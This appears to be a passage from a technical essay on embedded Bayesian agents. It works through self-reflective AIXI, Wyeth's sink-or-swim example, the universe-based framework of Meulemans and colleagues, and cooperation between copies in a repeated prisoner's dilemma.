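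For a single decision, however, that bias can matter a lot. A difference of 30 bits allows the two models to disagree by a factor of a billion about one percept, as long as this doesn't happen often. For example, taking a pill can still be evidence of illness in the joint model when it isn't in the separate models. And if the agent never takes an action, it never receives a percept that could correct either model's predictions about that action. The constant factors limit only the disagreement about what actually happens, which is enough for induction, but choosing also requires predictions about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

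Self-reflective AIXI handles interference with its actions differently from the variant of AIXI that recalculates its past choices. If something always swaps left and right, that variant can learn to choose right in order to go left. Self-reflective AIXI chooses left and ends up going right, because its history contains the actions that occurred and it therefore calculates which action it would like to occur. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a theory of choice should identify the best action for an agent that has control. The agent still chooses correctly if the interference only causes random slips that are equally likely for every action. If its choice has no effect, all choices are equally good.

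### The price of distrusting oneself

In Wyeth's "sink or swim" example, staying on the island is worth 0.3, while jumping in and then swimming is worth 0.9. If the agent expects to swim with probability $q$ after jumping, then jumping is worth $0.9q$, so the agent jumps only if $q$ is above one third.

Distrust can lead to a wrong choice even above that threshold. An agent with $q = 0.5$ values jumping at 0.45, though it would in fact swim and get 0.9. If it could instead wait for a ferry, with a value of 0.5, it would wait. Its beliefs about water, ferries and islands may all be correct, and it chooses wrongly only because it mispredicts what it would do after jumping.

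Wyeth's broken theorem was meant to show that an agent which is almost certain how it behaves is safe from this error. A small example shows how such an agent can still go wrong when actions count as evidence. Let the agent have two hypotheses about itself, which agree about the world:

- With weight 0.999, it always stays on the island, but would swim if it were in the water.
- With weight 0.001, it jumps half the time, and then swims with probability only 0.01.

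The agent is 99.9 per cent certain of the first hypothesis about itself, which is correct. But that hypothesis gives jumping probability zero, so when the agent considers jumping, only the second hypothesis remains. Jumping is then worth $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$, so the agent stays and loses two thirds of the value it could have had. If someone pushed it in, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim, as the first hypothesis predicts.

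Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that special "cooperative" oracles might allow a repair. His list of later posts, which runs to August 2026, includes one on the reflective version of Solomonoff's prior, but none of the titles refers to a repair.

### Universes instead of environments

Meulemans and colleagues develop the joint approach into a general framework for what they call embedded Bayesian agents. Such an agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and percepts together. The agent's mixture $\rho$ over universes contains a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid h,a)$. The agent updates the weights of the universes using both its actions and its percepts.

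The mixture doesn't specify how the agent chooses its actions, and several rules are possible. An agent that plays an embedded best response, such as Joint AIXI, maximises over all its future actions, using the environment model and ignoring the self-model. A one-step planner, such as Wyeth's agent, maximises over its next action only and uses the self-model for the later ones. A $k$-step planner maximises over its next $k$ actions and uses the self-model after that.

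How far the agent should maximise depends on whether its model of itself is right. The table compares two agents: the swimmer, which wrongly gives itself a 0.25 probability of swimming, and the earlier agent, which correctly predicts that pressing a button today will leave it stuck with the worse door tomorrow.

| Actions the agent maximises over | Value of jumping and of staying | Value of pressing and of not pressing |
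|---|---|---|
| The next one | 0.225 and 0.3, so it stays | 0.11 and 0.99, so it doesn't press |
| The next two | 0.9 and 0.3, so it jumps | 1.1 and 1, so it presses |

Planning two steps ahead corrects the swimmer's mistake, because the agent now assumes it can choose to swim. The same assumption makes the other agent press the button and lose the better door. An agent that maximises further ahead assumes it will control its later actions instead of predicting them. This helps only if it will have that control.

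Meulemans and colleagues prove that the mixture's predictions converge if it has a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent. They also require the mixture to give every finite history a positive probability, so that the agent can evaluate actions it doesn't expect to take. To approach the best achievable value under their own beliefs, $k$-step planners need a version of the off-policy condition from Self-AIXI's theorem. The swimmer example shows that this condition is a strong assumption.

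### Why copies might cooperate

A universe can describe connections between the agent and its surroundings that separate models leave out. Two robots may run the same program, for example, so what one of them does is evidence about the other. Meulemans and colleagues measure this structural similarity by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the weights of its policy $\pi$ and its environment $\nu$:

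$$S = \log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose each of two players either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability. There is an even chance that they are copies, and otherwise their policies are independent. The universe in which both cooperate has weight $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.375$, compared with 0.25 under independence, so its similarity is about 0.58 bits. If all universes have similarity zero, the agent learns nothing about the environment from its actions, and the embedded agent behaves just like one with separate models.

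The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting brings 1 more for any fixed choice by the other player, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. But an agent that is sure it is playing against an exact copy of itself expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates if it chooses evidentially.

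Meulemans and colleagues also study players who are copies but don't know it. The players meet repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a player would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who also defects. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

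$$c_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Cooperating gains 1 if the other is a copy and loses 1 if not, so the agent cooperates once $c_k$ is above one half.

For example, let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 2^{-k}$, so that 5 per cent of the prior belongs to policies that would go on defecting forever. Then $c_k$ is 0.40 after three rounds and 0.504 after four. The two players defect four times and then cooperate forever, because each has seen the other match its moves. If policies that defect forever have 20 per cent of the prior instead, and the rest still halves each round, $c_k$ never rises above 0.36 and the players defect forever. The rewards and the rule of choice are the same in both cases, and only the prior differs.

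### Equilibria that depend on beliefs

Both outcomes are subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent's policy is the best response under its own model and the model's predictions match what happens. In repeated games where every agent sees all moves and knows its own rewards, agents that play embedded best responses approach such equilibria if they have a grain of truth.

But an agent's model can fit everything that happens and still be wrong about actions nobody takes. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define an objective version, the embedded equilibrium, which adds a dependency distribution specifying what the others would do if one agent took an action it never takes in equilibrium. If a laboratory always runs the same program for both players, then if one defected, both would, so neither can gain by abandoning cooperation. If the distribution instead holds the other player's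 policy fixed, a player who defects gets a payoff of 3, and the embedded equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The players' actual moves don't determine this distribution. Two players who cooperate in every round produce the same record whether or not their programs are linked. A designer can specify whether they are linked, or a process such as genetic inheritance may make the players similar, but predicting the result of a deviation requires knowing about that link.

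Agents with separate models can also learn to cooperate if they don't know the rules of the game. Meulemans and colleagues describe one whose hypotheses include an environment that copies the agent's last move. This agent cooperates under the same condition on $\alpha$ as the embedded agent, but it does so because it thinks its choice causes the other player's choice. They argue that the embedded agent has a better reason for a large $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents has a short description. This contrast seems weaker under a universal prior, because a program that copies its input is also very short.

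In this more general setting, agents must also learn what brings reward and may see only part of what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium for suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic and so never test that belief, as AIXI does with a dogmatic prior. Consistent predictions of itself and others therefore don't guarantee that an agent chooses well.

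### What a universal prior adds

Meulemans and colleagues then choose a prior over universes that gives more weight to shorter programs. To get a grain of truth, they use either a reflective oracle or a reflective universal inductor, which they introduce and prove to exist. The inductor is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the inductor itself. With it, an agent can consistently predict others who are predicting it in the same way.

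They also prove that, under a prior of Solomonoff's kind, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information. This is because such a prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If a program for one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two copies of that agent takes little more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000.

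This makes the copies far more probable than any particular pair of unrelated agents, but there are vastly more unrelated pairs. When we add up all the pairs, the long programs largely cancel out, and $\alpha$ depends on the few bits needed to specify "run one program twice" instead of "run two programs". If the first instruction is five bits longer, the odds in favour of copies are 1 to 32. By the condition above, the players then eventually cooperate if policies that defect forever against a defector have a total prior weight of 1/64, but not if that weight is 1/16. A change of universal machine can easily shift a weight by two bits, so the prior's bias towards similar agents doesn't by itself determine whether they cooperate.

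### Where the value function enters

In this framework, a model of one's own future gives a value function more directly than in any of the earlier designs. The value of a history is the discounted reward that $\rho$ predicts will follow it. Because $\rho$ already predicts the agent's actions, the calculation doesn't require inferring hidden actions or adding a separate policy or plan. The reward and discount factor still have to be specified.

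This value function doesn't determine what the agent does. An agent that samples its actions from its self-model, much as Ortega's does, keeps its habits even if it assigns another action a higher value, whereas a one-step planner with the same model switches to the better action.

Requiring an accurate self-prediction doesn't determine what a program does, and reflective oracles show this even without rewards. A modified version of the earlier program outputs 1 when the oracle says the program will output 1 with probability above one half, and outputs 0 otherwise. The oracle can answer yes, answer no or toss a fair coin, and each response makes the program behave in a way consistent with that response. The program's behaviour therefore depends entirely on which response the oracle gives.

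Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Each action shifts weight towards the universes where the agent takes that action, and the agent picks the action that favours universes with high rewards. The preference for high rewards comes from the agent's rule for choosing actions. If we replace the maximum in Wyeth's formula with a minimum, comparing values through the oracle still works, and the resulting agent seeks the lowest reward but can predict itself just as consistently.
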